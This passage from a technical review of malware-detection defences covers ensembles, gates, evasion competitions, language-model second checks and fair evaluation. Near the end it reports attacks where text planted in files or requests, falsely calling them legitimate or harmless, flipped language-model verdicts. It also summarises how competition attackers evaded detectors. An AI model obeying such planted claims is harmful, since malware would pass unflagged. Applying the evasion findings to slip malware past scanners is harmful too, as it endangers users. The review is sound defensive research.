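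Random selection mainly helps by disrupting an attacker's search. Many black-box attacks compare the scores of successive variants, and these are harder to interpret when each comes from a different model. Researchers call a system that keeps changing in this way a moving target defence. *StratDef* (2022), which introduced the idea to malware detection, generates a group of models and works out a strategy for choosing among them. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) retires the whole pool of models after a set number of queries and replaces it with one prepared in advance. This limits what an attacker can learn about any one pool, but the defender has to keep training new ones.

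A fair test of a moving target defence needs attackers who expect the model to change. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) reports the first such evaluation for malware, using existing transfer and query attacks and new versions designed to get past these defences.

### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Distillation trains one small model, the student, to imitate an ensemble, the teacher. The vendor runs the teacher once on every training file and records its probabilities. Only the student scans users' files, so scanning takes no longer than it would with any single model of that size.

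Dautartas and colleagues distilled their own ensemble, which sorts files into malware and five kinds of harmless software. They first softened the teacher's probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T, with T = 5, and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the teacher gives a file 0.6 for malware, 0.3 for security tools and 0.1 for office tools, the softened values are about 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27. The smaller values now count for more, so the student also learns that the file somewhat resembles a security tool. The training loss was

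0.9 · T² · KL(q ‖ p) + 0.1 · CE,

where q and p are the softened outputs of teacher and student, KL measures how far apart they are, and CE is the student's ordinary error on the true label.

The team built the student to help the attacker, because some members of the teacher ensemble have no usable gradients. The attack trained against the student and then worked on the ensemble, which suggests that the two had similar weaknesses. Distillation is attractive because the student was nearly as accurate as the teacher (84.6% of test files against 85.3%), but a vendor shouldn't assume that a student inherits whatever robustness its teacher gained from having several members.

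The teacher can also use information that would be too slow to collect during a scan. Ponte and colleagues report that Ngo and colleagues (2023) trained a large teacher on both static and dynamic features and a small student on static features alone, so the student never has to run a file. The student can learn which static features tend to accompany malicious behaviour, but it can't detect behaviour that those features don't reflect.

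### PEberus and the 2020 competition

Microsoft's evasion competitions tested ensembles against human attackers. In 2020, a detector had to flag fewer than 1% of harmless files, catch at least 90% of unaltered malware and answer within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious programs and tried to alter them to evade the detectors without changing their behaviour in a sandbox. They could query the detectors freely. Only two teams submitted a valid detector, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), and the organisers added a set of EMBER trees.

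The winning detector was PEberus, built by a team at the Technical University of Braunschweig and described in *Against All Odds* (2020). It raises an alarm if any of its parts does, and the parts fall into three groups:

- Structural checks address the "semantic gap", the difference between what a classifier reads in a file and what Windows uses when it runs the program. They look for signs such as duplicate sections and extra bytes between or after sections.
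- Several classification models of different kinds judge the file.
- A stateful defence remembers earlier submissions, so that it can recognise an attacker who keeps sending variants of one file.

| Detector | Evasions | Share of working altered files that evaded it |
|---|---|---|
| PEberus | 65 | 23% |
| SECRET's random forest | 165 | 58% |
| Organisers' EMBER trees | 270 | 94% |

*Against All Odds* does not give separate results for each part, so it is unclear whether the structural checks, the models or the memory of earlier files contributed most. Ceschin and Botacin (2021), in *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning*, report that their first attempts, which added text and random bytes, evaded the EMBER trees 36 times, their own random forest 8 times and PEberus 0 times. The structural checks look for this kind of change, so they may have contributed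 to that result.

The files that evaded detection hid malware inside another program. At first, 21 such files evaded PEberus. When the attackers also disguised the hidden program, altered versions of all 50 evaded all three detectors. The 150 evasions took 741 queries, or about five each. PEberus stopped 77% of the working files that attackers submitted, but this team still got all 50 programs past it.

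The time limit may have contributed to this. SECRET, the group both attackers belonged to, argued that a detector would have to extract the hidden program before classifying it, and that five seconds was too short. The group also noticed that the competition's models flagged most Windows system files as malware. Evidently, a detector can pass a 1% false-positive test on one collection of harmless files and still be unusable on an ordinary computer.

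### The 2021 competition

The next year's contest had six detectors, and this time a single model won. It was another random forest from Ceschin and Botacin, with a strict threshold and without the string-based features that had proved easy to manipulate. Attackers evaded it 162 times.

Mosquera's layered system, described in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, was designed to slow attackers down and came second with 193 evasions. It compared each file with malware it had already caught, applied structural checks partly taken from PEberus, ran several tree models trained on different data, and finally used a randomised group of neural networks. Applebaum's set of classifiers, described in *Kipple*, was built to detect attempts at evasion and came third with 231 evasions. The other three detectors were evaded 714, 734 and 1,840 times.

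The gap between first and second place is too small to show that one model is better than several. Attackers also chose which detectors to concentrate on, and the winning defenders, who had inside knowledge of their own model, also won as attackers. But the result shows that a single model with carefully chosen features and threshold can match a much more complicated design.

CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that attackers made almost 90,000 submissions and that the best detectors were evaded less than 0.2% of the time. That percentage is calculated per submission, so every failed attempt lowers it. An attacker who succeeds on the 500th try has an evasion rate of only 0.2% but still has working malware that evades the detector. One participant made 55,701 queries, most of the total, and achieved 114 evasions.

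The leading attackers got between 25 and 32 of the 50 malicious programs past all six detectors, a success rate of 50–64%. The winners achieved 196 of a possible 300 evasions with only 600 queries.

### SLIFER, a pipeline that stops at the first alarm

SLIFER arranges its detectors roughly from fastest to slowest. It first checks each file against about 2,700 signatures, then runs MalConv, which reads the first megabyte, and then the EMBER trees. If none of these flags the file, an emulator imitates Windows and records what the program does, and a transformer called Nebula classifies the record. If a stage fails to process a file, the next one takes over. SLIFER treats a file that no stage flags as harmless.

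The detection figures in the table come from 17,500 malicious and 10,000 harmless files collected in 2022. The times are averages over a smaller sample, measured on a powerful workstation with two graphics processors. Each detector uses its original threshold.

| Detector | Malware detected | Harmless files flagged | Seconds per malicious file | Seconds per harmless file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 34% | 0.89% | 0.029 | 0.065 |
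| MalConv | 74% | 4.8% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| EMBER trees | 75% | 0.28% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Emulator and Nebula | 41% | 0.78% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| SLIFER without emulation | 88% | 5.8% | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Full SLIFER | 89% | 6.4% | 0.20 | 6.3 |

The pipeline detects 14 percentage points more malware than the trees alone, but flags about 23 times as many harmless files. MalConv causes most of the false alarms. Its threshold should have given 1% false positives, but that figure came from its original test data. On an older collection, the full pipeline detected 94% of malware with 4.1% false positives, while the trees alone detected 91% with 0.41%.

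In a fairer comparison, Ponte and colleagues adjusted SLIFER's thresholds on half of the 2022 files and loosened the trees' threshold to match SLIFER's false positive rate. On the other half, the trees detected 95% of malware at 7.1% false positives, and SLIFER detected 92% at 6.1%. So for unaltered files at this level of false positives, SLIFER offers no clear advantage over its best member. Both false positive rates are more than 60 times the 0.1% in the sample budget, and the study doesn't show which would do better at 0.1%.

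Emulation contributes little partly because it often fails. The emulator could not process 45% of the 2022 files when it ran alone. If SLIFER flagged every file it could not fully analyse, detection would rise to 96%, but false positives would rise to 26%. Treating these files as harmless keeps the system usable but lets malware through when the emulator crashes.

### Detection of transferred attacks

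The evidence for SLIFER is stronger on altered files. The researchers took 1,000 malicious files that the EMBER trees detected and added content from harmless software to try to evade the trees. When they added the content as new sections, 388 files evaded the trees, and when they added it to the end of the file, 469 did. They then ran these evasive files through the SLIFER pipeline, which had detected all of them before they were altered.

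| | New sections | Content at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIFER | 86% | 87% |
| Without emulation | 76% | 80% |
| Without signatures | 71% | 77% |
| Emulator and Nebula alone | 45% | 44% |

The trees alone would score zero in this table because the test includes only files that had evaded them. The benefit is clearer across the full set of 1,000 files, where the attack with new sections evaded the trees on 388. About 54 of those also evaded the full pipeline, and about 93 evaded the version without emulation. The pipeline would have stopped the other 612 because the trees still recognised them. The attack's success rate was therefore about 5% against the full pipeline, compared with 39% against the trees alone.

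These are transfer attacks, designed to evade one member without accounting for the others. Ponte and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade the whole pipeline, and the competitions suggest that such attacks can do much better.

The signatures' contribution is also fragile. Twenty files matched a signature only after alteration, because the added content happened to contain something suspicious. In one case, the supposedly harmless program it came from was probably malware. An attacker could avoid these matches by checking the added content against the same public signatures. Alteration could also stop a signature from working, since some rules apply only to files below a certain size.

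Adjusting the thresholds raised detection of files with new sections from 86% to 88%, and from 76% to 81% without emulation, mostly because the trees' threshold fell from 0.82 to 0.44. The attackers had prepared their files against the old threshold, so part of this gain would probably disappear if they prepared them against the new one.

### The cost of passing every stage

Ponte and colleagues describe SLIFER's overhead as "negligible", which is reasonable for malicious files. The early stages catch most of them, so the full pipeline averages 0.20 seconds, close to the trees' 0.15. But harmless files, which make up nearly all the files a scanner checks, pass through every stage unless one stage raises a false alarm.

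If 1% of files are malicious, the average time for the full pipeline is

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 6.3 = 6.2 seconds.

The same calculation gives 0.34 seconds without emulation and 0.22 for the trees alone. The full pipeline takes about 28 times as long as the trees, and longer than sending every file straight to the emulator, which would average 3.0 seconds. By these measurements, stopping at the first alarm is faster than emulating everything only if more than 60% of files are malicious.

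The 6.3-second figure may be too high. When measured separately, the four stages take a total of 3.3 seconds per harmless file. The times vary so much, with a standard deviation of 19 seconds, that a few very slow files could explain the difference. But even at 3.3 seconds, the full pipeline would take 15 times as long as the trees.

Neither figure meets the sample budget's half-second limit for a laptop. The version without emulation averages less than that, but with a standard deviation of 0.84 seconds, its P99 latency is very unlikely to be within the limit, even on the researchers' workstation. The full pipeline would probably also miss the cloud limit, which requires 99.9% of files to finish within 8 seconds. Sending only doubtful files to the cloud would reduce the load, but not the time each file takes.

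For a service that scans 1,000,000 files a day, emulation adds 5.9 million seconds of computing a day, enough to keep 68 machines running continuously. If 10,000 of the files are malicious and attackers have altered them all by adding sections, as in the transfer test, emulation would catch about 390 more of them, or one for every four hours or so of added computing. It would also raise about 5,900 more false alarms.

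## Running extra checks only on doubtful files

SLIFER's emulator takes so much time because every file that raises no alarm has to pass through it. A gate avoids this by letting the first check clear files as well as block them, so only doubtful files go on to the slower check. Microsoft Defender's cloud query works this way.

### The arithmetic of a gate

If the first check takes time t₁, the second takes t₂ and the gate escalates a share p of files, the mean time per file is

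T = t₁ + p · t₂.

If the first check takes 20 milliseconds, the second takes 2 seconds, and 1% of files need the second check, the mean time per file is 20 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 40 milliseconds. Running both checks on every file would take 2,020 milliseconds per file, about 50 times as long.

The mean is 40 milliseconds, but 99% of files get a verdict in 20 milliseconds and the other 1% wait just over two seconds. Someone who opens 50 new files a day will face that delay about once every two days. P99 latency may not reveal the delay either. It is 20 milliseconds if the gate escalates 0.9% of files and more than two seconds if it escalates 1.1%. Anyone judging a gate therefore needs to know what share of files it escalates and how long those files take, as well as the mean latency.

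*CT0* (2026), which describes a security language model with a fast and a slow mode, gives the break-even point. A gate is faster than running the slow check on everything if p is below 1 − t₁/t₂, which is 99% in this example. Most gates meet this condition easily, but in one of *CT0*'s tasks, choosing evidence for malware reports, every case went on to the slow mode after a time-consuming first pass, so the combination was slower than the slow mode alone. Adding a gate can also reduce accuracy, as it did by 14.2 points on a task where the fast mode alone was nearly perfect.

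The usual gate has two thresholds. It blocks files that score above the upper one, clears files that score below the lower one and escalates the rest. If the first check blocks a share a of malicious files and escalates a share e, and the second check detects a share r₂ of those it receives, then

recall = a + e · r₂.

Published results for one detector show what this can gain. S1Mal, from *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, detected 93.47% of malware at a 1.45% false positive rate and 59.15% at 0.1%. A gate with its thresholds at those two points would block 59% of malware immediately and escalate another 34%, along with only 1.35% of harmless files. Suppose the second check detected 90% of the malware it received and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless files. The whole system would then detect 90% of malware at a false positive rate of about 0.17%. (The 0.1%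 threshold rests on only six harmless files, so these figures are rough. S1Mal also decompiles each program, which would make it a slow first check.)

If a service scans 1,000,000 files a day and 1,000 of them are malicious, this gate would send about 13,800 files for extra checks. At 2 seconds per file, those checks would take less than eight hours of computing time.

### When the first model is confidently wrong

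Recall cannot exceed a + e, however good the second check is, because the second check never runs on malware that the first one clears. In the S1Mal example, this limit is 93.47%. A gate helps with files near the first model's threshold, but an attacker can avoid the second check by pushing a file's score far below that threshold.

Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, gives an example in which MalConv classified a new variant of LockBit ransomware as harmless with 99.2% confidence. A gate that relied on MalConv's confidence would have let it through.

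The most detailed measurements come from web security, where a fast model screens requests to a website and escalates suspicious ones. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) removed one family of attacks at a time from a model's training data and tested the model on that family. They set each threshold to escalate about 5% of harmless requests. The table shows how often three trained models escalated path traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside a website's own folder.

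| First model | Family in the training data | Family left out |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a text-reading network | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| Laya, retrained on known attacks | 99.3% | 31.1% |
| Model counting short character sequences | 97.3% | 2.1% |

The models were often confident in their mistakes. Over ten training runs that differed only in random details, ModernBERT gave between 37% and 60% of the unfamiliar attacks a below 5% probability of being attacks. All ten runs escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from known families, so a test on familiar attacks would not have revealed the difference. Averaging the runs' probabilities did not solve the problem.

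Two hosted models, Jev and Clef, did much better, escalating at least 97.6% of every family at the same 5% limit. They are decision models, a type of language model that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. The researchers did not train them on the known attacks, but the models' makers do not disclose all the training data, which may include these public attacks. Both models also escalated fewer attacks under a tighter limit. When only 0.1% of harmless requests could be escalated, Clef escalated as little as 68% of a family.

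Some gates use a separate measure of uncertainty instead of the score, in the hope that altered files will look unusual. *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (2021) tested this on several detectors, using 1,112 malicious Android apps altered to evade a substitute model. The attacks could make the detectors' uncertainty estimates useless, even when they had been reliable on ordinary apps. Detectors that combined different kinds of features resisted better. Kisielewicz and colleagues had modest success with a measure of how far a request lay from the training data, which raised one ModernBERT model's escalation rate for unfamiliar path traversal attacks from 81% to 87%.

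A simpler option is a first check that isn't trained on past attacks. When a public set of hand-written rules forwarded the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, the combination escalated at least 89% of each family left out of training. But it escalated only 73% of recent exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone, because many of those exploits matched no rule.

### When too many files look doubtful

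A gate saves time only while p, the share of files escalated, stays small. In the opening example, raising p from 1% to 10% increases the mean time per file from 40 to 220 milliseconds. The effect can be far worse on a busy server, because files start to queue.

Suppose a cloud service receives 100 files a second and has four machines for the second check, each taking 2 seconds per file. Together they can check two files a second, which is twice what they need when 1% of files are doubtful. If that share rises to 5%, five doubtful files arrive each second and the backlog grows by three. After four seconds, 12 files are waiting, so a new arrival waits 6 seconds and takes 2 more to check, which uses up the eight seconds in the sample budget. After a minute, a new arrival waits a minute and a half. If the service lets files run when time expires, malware in the queue gets through even if nobody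 has altered it to look harmless.

*A Panda?* (2020) showed that attackers can cause such slowdowns deliberately. It studied image-recognition networks with several exits, which let them stop early on easy images. Changes to the images too small for a person to notice kept the networks running longer, and ordinary adversarial training did not prevent this.

Kisielewicz and colleagues measured the same risk for their web gate. If the slow check can handle ten requests a second and 5% of ordinary requests escalate, 200 ordinary requests a second will fill it. Clef escalated 97% of harmless requests padded with about 3,000 meaningless characters, so about ten of these a second would fill the slow check, while Jev escalated 43%, so it would take about 23. A filter that rejected requests of that length would also have rejected 7% of the genuine requests in the collection.

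Ordinary software can have the same effect without any attacker. On one website, Jev escalated 88% of harmless requests because the site's own program kept sending a stray pair of brackets. A malware scanner might similarly escalate many harmless files when a popular program's update looks unlike anything in the training data. Concept drift will tend to raise the share of escalated files more gradually.

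A vendor can limit how many doubtful files each customer may send, keep spare capacity, and raise an alert when the share of files escalated starts to rise. Raising the gate's threshold under load would also shorten the queue, but the files no longer escalated would receive only the first model's verdict.

### A defence based on ten random passes

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, apply a gate inside a single detector. Their base model is a neural network that reads 2,381 EMBER features. The defence runs it ten times on each file, switching off a random part of the network each time, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. It treats the model as sure if the ten outputs are close together and the file as doubtful if they vary widely.

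For doubtful files, the first component, Trust-Raw Override, consults a second model. This model uses 368 simpler measurements, including byte frequencies, hashed import and export tables and section properties. The final probability is

p = (1 − w) · p_main + w · p_raw,

where the weight w rises with uncertainty. If the main model gives 0.3, the second gives 0.8 and w is 0.6, the result is 0.60.

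The paper describes the simpler measurements as harder to manipulate. But the EMBER set already includes byte frequencies and imports, and an attacker can change both by adding content, so the second model may share many of the first one's weaknesses.

The second component, bit-depth reduction, rounds features more coarsely as uncertainty grows, which removes small changes. At 8 bits, values are rounded to the nearest whole number, at 6 bits to the nearest multiple of 4 and at 4 bits to the nearest multiple of 16. If an attacker changes a feature from 97 to 102, the change has no effect at 4 bits because both values round to 96. But rounding enlarges a small change that crosses a boundary, so moving the feature from 103 to 105 changes the rounded value from 96 to 112.

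The coarsest setting may never have been used, because it starts at an uncertainty of 0.3. The paper defines uncertainty as the variance of ten probabilities, which cannot exceed about 0.28, so no file could reach 0.3 unless the thresholds moved or the paper measured uncertainty on another scale. The thresholds do adapt during use. According to the paper, the system raises them under attack to consult the second model more often, but higher thresholds would make it do so less often.

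The table gives the main published results. Attack success is an average over several attacks.

| Detector | Clean accuracy | Malware detected | Attack success | Overhead | Median latency | P99 latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.4% | 93.0% | 72.3% | 1.0× | 12 ms | 45 ms |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 91.8% | 28.6% | 10.0× | 120 ms | 450 ms |
| Chunk smoothing | 89.3% | 90.3% | 43.3% | 4.0× | 48 ms | 289 ms |
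| Full new defence | 91.0% | 93.0% | 34.4% | 1.76× | 21 ms | 76 ms |

Halving the attack success rate for less than twice the computation would be a good result. However, the main attacks changed lists of features, not programs. The paper also reports an attack adapted to the defence, but it succeeded less often than one of the standard attacks (31.5% compared with 37.2%). An attacker who knows the defence could still use the standard attack, so the adapted one was probably too weak to be a good test.

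A further test, described as preserving the malware's function, has an overall success rate of 24.9%. The listed checks cover file structure, such as valid sections and import tables. The figures for preserved function equal the attack success rate multiplied by the share of files that passed those checks, which suggests they were calculated rather than measured by running the altered programs.

### Auditing the 1.76× overhead

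The overhead figure excludes the time needed to read files and extract features, because Chaudhary and Doppalpudi used features extracted beforehand. It could therefore overstate or understate the defence's full overhead. In the sample budget's laptop classifier, the model takes only 0.01 of the 0.05 seconds spent on each file. If the model alone took 1.76 times as long, the total would rise to 0.058 seconds, an overhead of 1.15×. If a doubtful file also needed a second extraction of the same length, it would take 0.098 seconds, almost twice as long as before.

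The defence also saves less time than a true gate would. Median latency rises by a factor of 1.75 and P99 latency by 1.69, so easy files slow down by almost the same proportion as hard ones, probably because the detector needs ten passes to determine whether a file is doubtful. A gate that used the score from a single pass would leave the median almost unchanged.

The throughput reported in the abstract, 1.26 million files a second, excludes the defence. With the ten passes included, throughput was 11,638 files a second, about 108 times lower, though part of the difference comes from a smaller batch size.

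The comparison with adversarial training is the most serious problem. According to the text, adversarial training makes training 8 to 12 times longer, but in the results it makes scanning ten times slower. Its latencies are 120, 280 and 450 milliseconds, each exactly ten times the undefended figures of 12, 28 and 45, and throughput is ten times lower. Adversarial training leaves a network's scanning time about the same, so the overhead should be about 1.0×. The increase in training time appears to have been applied to scanning.

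With that correction, adversarial training has a lower attack success rate than the new defence (28.6% compared with 34.4%) and scans faster. The new defence detects slightly more unaltered malware (93.0% compared with 91.8%) and avoids the long training. The claim that it is 5.7 times more efficient than adversarial training no longer holds.

The figure for chunk smoothing is also hard to interpret, because that defence relies on voting over pieces of a file, and a list of 2,381 features has no such pieces.

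The paper defines "clean accuracy", unusually, as the percentage of *harmless* files classified correctly, so a figure of 91.0% implies a false positive rate of about 9%. A service that scans 999,000 harmless files a day would have about 90,000 false alarms, compared with 999 at the sample budget's limit of 0.1%. If the definition is a mistake and the figure covers both classes in equal numbers, detecting 93% of malware with 91% overall accuracy would leave 89% accuracy on harmless files, or 11% false positives. The undefended model has nearly the same problem, so the defence didn't cause it, but the results provide little evidence about performance at a usable threshold.

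The paper defines an efficiency score as robustness (1 − attack success rate) divided by overhead, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The last column shows this score recomputed from the published figures, without rescaling.

| Version | Attack success | Overhead | Published score | Recomputed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.3% | 1.00× | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Override only | 42.1% | 1.40× | 0.71 | 0.41 |
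| Bit-depth reduction only | 44.5% | 1.30× | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Both, fixed thresholds | 38.8% | 1.85× | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Full system | 34.4% | 1.76× | 0.82 | 0.37 |

The full system has the highest published score, but under the paper's formula each component scores higher alone. Rescaling cannot explain the difference, because it would not change the order. The full system still has the lowest attack success rate of the five, so a vendor with spare computing power might reasonably prefer it. Adversarial training would score 0.71 if its overhead were corrected to 1.0×.

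The paper also miscalculates the cost of scanning a million files, giving $133 without a defence and $235 with it. The $133 is actually the price of renting one graphics processor for 24 hours at $5.56 an hour. At the published throughput, a million files would take 49 seconds without the defence and 86 seconds with it, costing about 8 and 13 cents. For a model this small, extracting features would probably cost much more than the defence.

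### Gmail's file-type router

A gate can also choose *which* further check a file receives. Gmail's malware scanner first looks for known signatures, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner specialised in that type, such as one for PDF documents, so Google doesn't have to run every scanner on every attachment. Google reports that Magika, a neural network that helps identify file types, allowed 11% more files to reach specialised scanners for malicious documents.

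*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* shows how this arrangement can weaken the whole system. An attacker who makes Magika misclassify a PDF as another file type doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner, because the file never reaches it. Magika was an easier target than the scanners behind it because it read only 1,536 bytes of each file and Google had published the version Gmail used, which gave the researchers full access to it.

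When attackers could change any byte, five changes were enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of files. When the files had to remain valid, 13 changes achieved a 90% success rate across seven common formats, and larger changes eventually succeeded every time.

These percentages measure how often the router made a mistake, not how often malware got through Gmail. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the complete system by sending a malicious PDF to their own account, with Google's permission. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and they also had to get past other checks on the file's name and type. The file's unusual name might have made a real recipient less likely to open it. The demonstration shows that misrouting can defeat the whole system, but not how often.

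Keeping the deployed model private was not enough to protect it. When the researchers used a substitute model to attack a retrained version, changing ten bytes still succeeded 35% of the time, and using more substitutes raised the rate. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model read also failed against an attacker who trained many substitutes. Adversarial training against ten-byte changes reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes reduced it below 90%.

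Google instead deployed a step that scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before passing them to the model. It uses one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten. The model learns to classify the scrambled bytes, but an attacker without the key cannot tell how changing the file will change the model's input. More rounds would hide more but also destroy the patterns the model uses to classify files.

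With this step in place, an attacker using 512 substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. The step added less than a microsecond of scanning time per file, a tiny fraction of what smoothing or an ensemble adds. However, it protects only the router and depends on the key staying secret. It suits file types because they differ in obvious ways. The researchers warn that it might reduce accuracy much more on harder tasks, which could include telling malware from harmless programs.

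### Language models as the second check

A language model can read a program's decompiled code, which is an approximate reconstruction of its source, and explain what the program seems to do. This is far too slow to do for every file, so developers usually propose it for the few that a faster check can't classify confidently.

Karbab's system, MAGMA, decompiles a program and selects five of its more complex functions. It compares them with a library of functions from known programs and gives the closest matches to a language model. The model assesses this evidence five times, with some randomness in its answers, and the system measures the disagreement among the verdicts as entropy. If the entropy is above 0.80, the file goes to a human analyst. This happens when the verdicts split three to two, which gives an entropy of 0.97, but a four-to-one split gives only 0.72, so the majority verdict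 stands.

| Method | Accuracy | Time per program |
|---|---|---|
| MAGMA | 98.4% | About 42 seconds |
| MAGMA without the language model | 95.8% | About 4.5 seconds |
| ResNeXt+, which reads programs as images | 97.2% | About 0.8 seconds |
| MalConv | 94.2% | About 0.3 seconds |

The language model adds 2.6 points of accuracy and about 37 seconds. The times listed for the separate stages add up to about 38 seconds with the language model and 6.5 without it, so the totals are approximate. The image network comes within 1.2 points in a fiftieth of the time. Karbab also reports a 4.2-point improvement against evasion attempts, but this is the same as the gap between MAGMA and MalConv on the ordinary test files. Karbab reports no separate test on files altered for evasion, so the claim of greater robustness is unproven.

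Karbab intends MAGMA for about 0.1% of daily traffic. For a service that scans 1,000,000 files a day, that would be 1,000 files, and checking them would take 11.7 hours on a workstation like the one in the study, with six graphics processors. If just over 0.2% of files were escalated, the workstation would be busy all day, and any higher share would create a growing backlog. At the test's rate of 4.2%, analysts would receive 42 of the 1,000 files each day. The real number would probably be higher, since the files that reach a second check are harder than average.

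The choice of language model strongly affects the results of the second check. *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler et al., 2026) tested eight models with the same instructions on 600 Windows programs, half of them malicious. Each model read about 40 of a program's functions, out of an average of about 1,000, and then classified the program as benign, suspicious or malicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best overall score, flagged 65% of the malware, escalated another 12% and cleared 23%. It cleared 94% of the harmless programs and flagged 4% as malicious. DeepSeek V4 Pro cleared only 3% of the malware, but also only a third of the harmless programs.

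In a test where half of the programs were malicious, 84% of those Gemini labeled "suspicious" were malware. If the same model judged every file in a service where 0.1% were malicious, only about 0.5% of the files it labeled suspicious would be malware. Gemini therefore needs a first check that removes most of the harmless files.

Having another language model review the suspicious files gave little benefit. Gemini 3.5 Flash cut the list from 44 programs to 35, but two of those it removed were malware. Gemini 3.1 Pro also missed more malware in large programs, flagging 33% of it in the largest fifth of files compared with 78% in the smallest.

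Even a rarely used language model can account for most of a system's computing time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a system that handled 422,509 computer events a day and sent 85 alerts, or 0.02% of the events, to a language model. The detectors that ran first took 11 microseconds per event, or about 5 seconds a day. The slower of two language models took 6.1 seconds per alert, or almost nine minutes a day. It still cost only $0.76 a day because it received so few events.

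A language model gives attackers another way to evade detection, since text they place in the file may mislead it. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* cites an attack in which text that falsely described a program's purpose as legitimate, stored in a part of the file that never runs, reversed 30 of 35 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the web tests by Kisielewicz and colleagues, adding a statement that a request was harmless cut the share of attacks escalated by a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 88% to 23%. The same statement had almost no effect on Jev. But when the researchers used Jev's probabilities to guide a search for more effective changes to the requests, they got 43% of attacks past it within 300 queries. Jev's answers to the same request vary, and when asked again about the requests that had got past it, it escalated them in 60% of its answers.

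## Testing clean accuracy, evasion and scan time

A defence can look better than it is if the tester gives it a looser threshold, attacks it with a weak tool or times only part of the scan. To avoid this, the tester should set the threshold first, then measure clean accuracy, evasion and scan time on the complete system at that threshold.

### Setting the threshold on separate files

The tester needs separate sets of files for training the model, calibrating the threshold and measuring the results. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the tester can run the detector on 100,000 harmless calibration files and choose the threshold that flags 100 of them.

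Many studies choose the threshold that gives the desired false positive rate on the test files, which nobody would have in real use. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, found that this could change the measured detection rate by more than 30%, and that the error generally grew as the false positive rate fell. Even a threshold chosen without the test files can miss its target. When they aimed for a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, with a small safety margin, a group of boosted-tree models flagged 0.149% of the harmless test files and a group of neural networks flagged 0.097%. The tester should therefore report the actual rate as well as the target.

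Measuring a low false positive rate also requires many harmless files. Nguyen and colleagues distrust any result for which the number of test files multiplied by the false positive rate is below 100. By that rule, measuring a rate of 0.1% requires at least 100,000 harmless files, and measuring a rate of 0.01% requires at least a million.

The size of the calibration set can also determine the false positive rate. Some intrusion detectors use the highest score among N harmless calibration items as their threshold, so a new harmless item has a 1 in N + 1 chance of exceeding it. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) reports that using less calibration data for one such detector raised its median number of false positives from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores stayed the same.

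A fair comparison tests defended and undefended models at the same false positive rate, because lowering the detection threshold catches more altered files even without a defence. The table gives invented results for two detectors, each at two thresholds.

| Detector | Threshold | Harmless files flagged | Unaltered malware detected | Altered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.90 | 0.1% | 88% | 52% |
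| Undefended | 0.55 | 1% | 96% | 71% |
| Defended | 0.92 | 0.1% | 86% | 54% |
| Defended | 0.60 | 1% | 95% | 70% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the defence lowers adversarial recall by one point. At 0.1%, it raises recall by two points on altered files and lowers it by two points on unaltered ones. Comparing the undefended model at a threshold of 0.90 with the defended one at 0.60 would misleadingly show an 18-point gain in adversarial recall.

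Real detectors show the same effect. One of the hardened detectors that Li and colleagues tested let through 40% of files altered with a PGD attack at a 0.5% false positive rate, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. (The set of attacked files also changed, so the threshold may not explain the whole fall.)

A pipeline or gate needs its thresholds tuned together, with every part running. When Ponte and colleagues tuned SLIFER as a whole, MalConv's threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.76 and the EMBER trees' threshold fell by almost half.

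### Choosing and dating the test files

Test files should be newer than both the training and the calibration files. A random split puts close relatives of the same malware in both the training and test sets, so much of the test set resembles what the model trained on. In experiments on *McNdroid* (2026), a collection of Android data spanning 12 years, detectors became less robust as malware evolved.

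The newest files are the hardest to label. Researchers usually rely on the verdicts of many antivirus products, and *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) reports that these can take several months to settle. A tester can collect files soon after the training period and label them some months later, when the verdicts are more stable.

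A common rule labels a file malicious if more than 30% of antivirus products flag it and harmless if none do, and discards the rest. Raff and Nicholas warn that this inflates accuracy, since the discarded files are often the hardest to classify. They also criticise taking harmless files from a fresh copy of Windows, because a model trained on these can learn to look for the words "Microsoft Windows" and treat everything else as malware. Harmless test files should come from many publishers and, if possible, from the organisation that will use the detector.

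The labelling rule also affects evasion results. In *REPLICANT*, average attack success rose from 78.8% to 94.1% when the researchers required four products instead of two to flag an app as malicious. The stricter rule removed many difficult apps, which gave the attackers better models to practise on and changed which apps they attacked.

### How drift and evasion interact

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines both problems in Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained seven kinds of model on static features (permissions and similar declarations) or dynamic ones (counts of system calls). They trained some models on apps from a single year and others on apps from all years up to a given date, then tested them on apps from later years.

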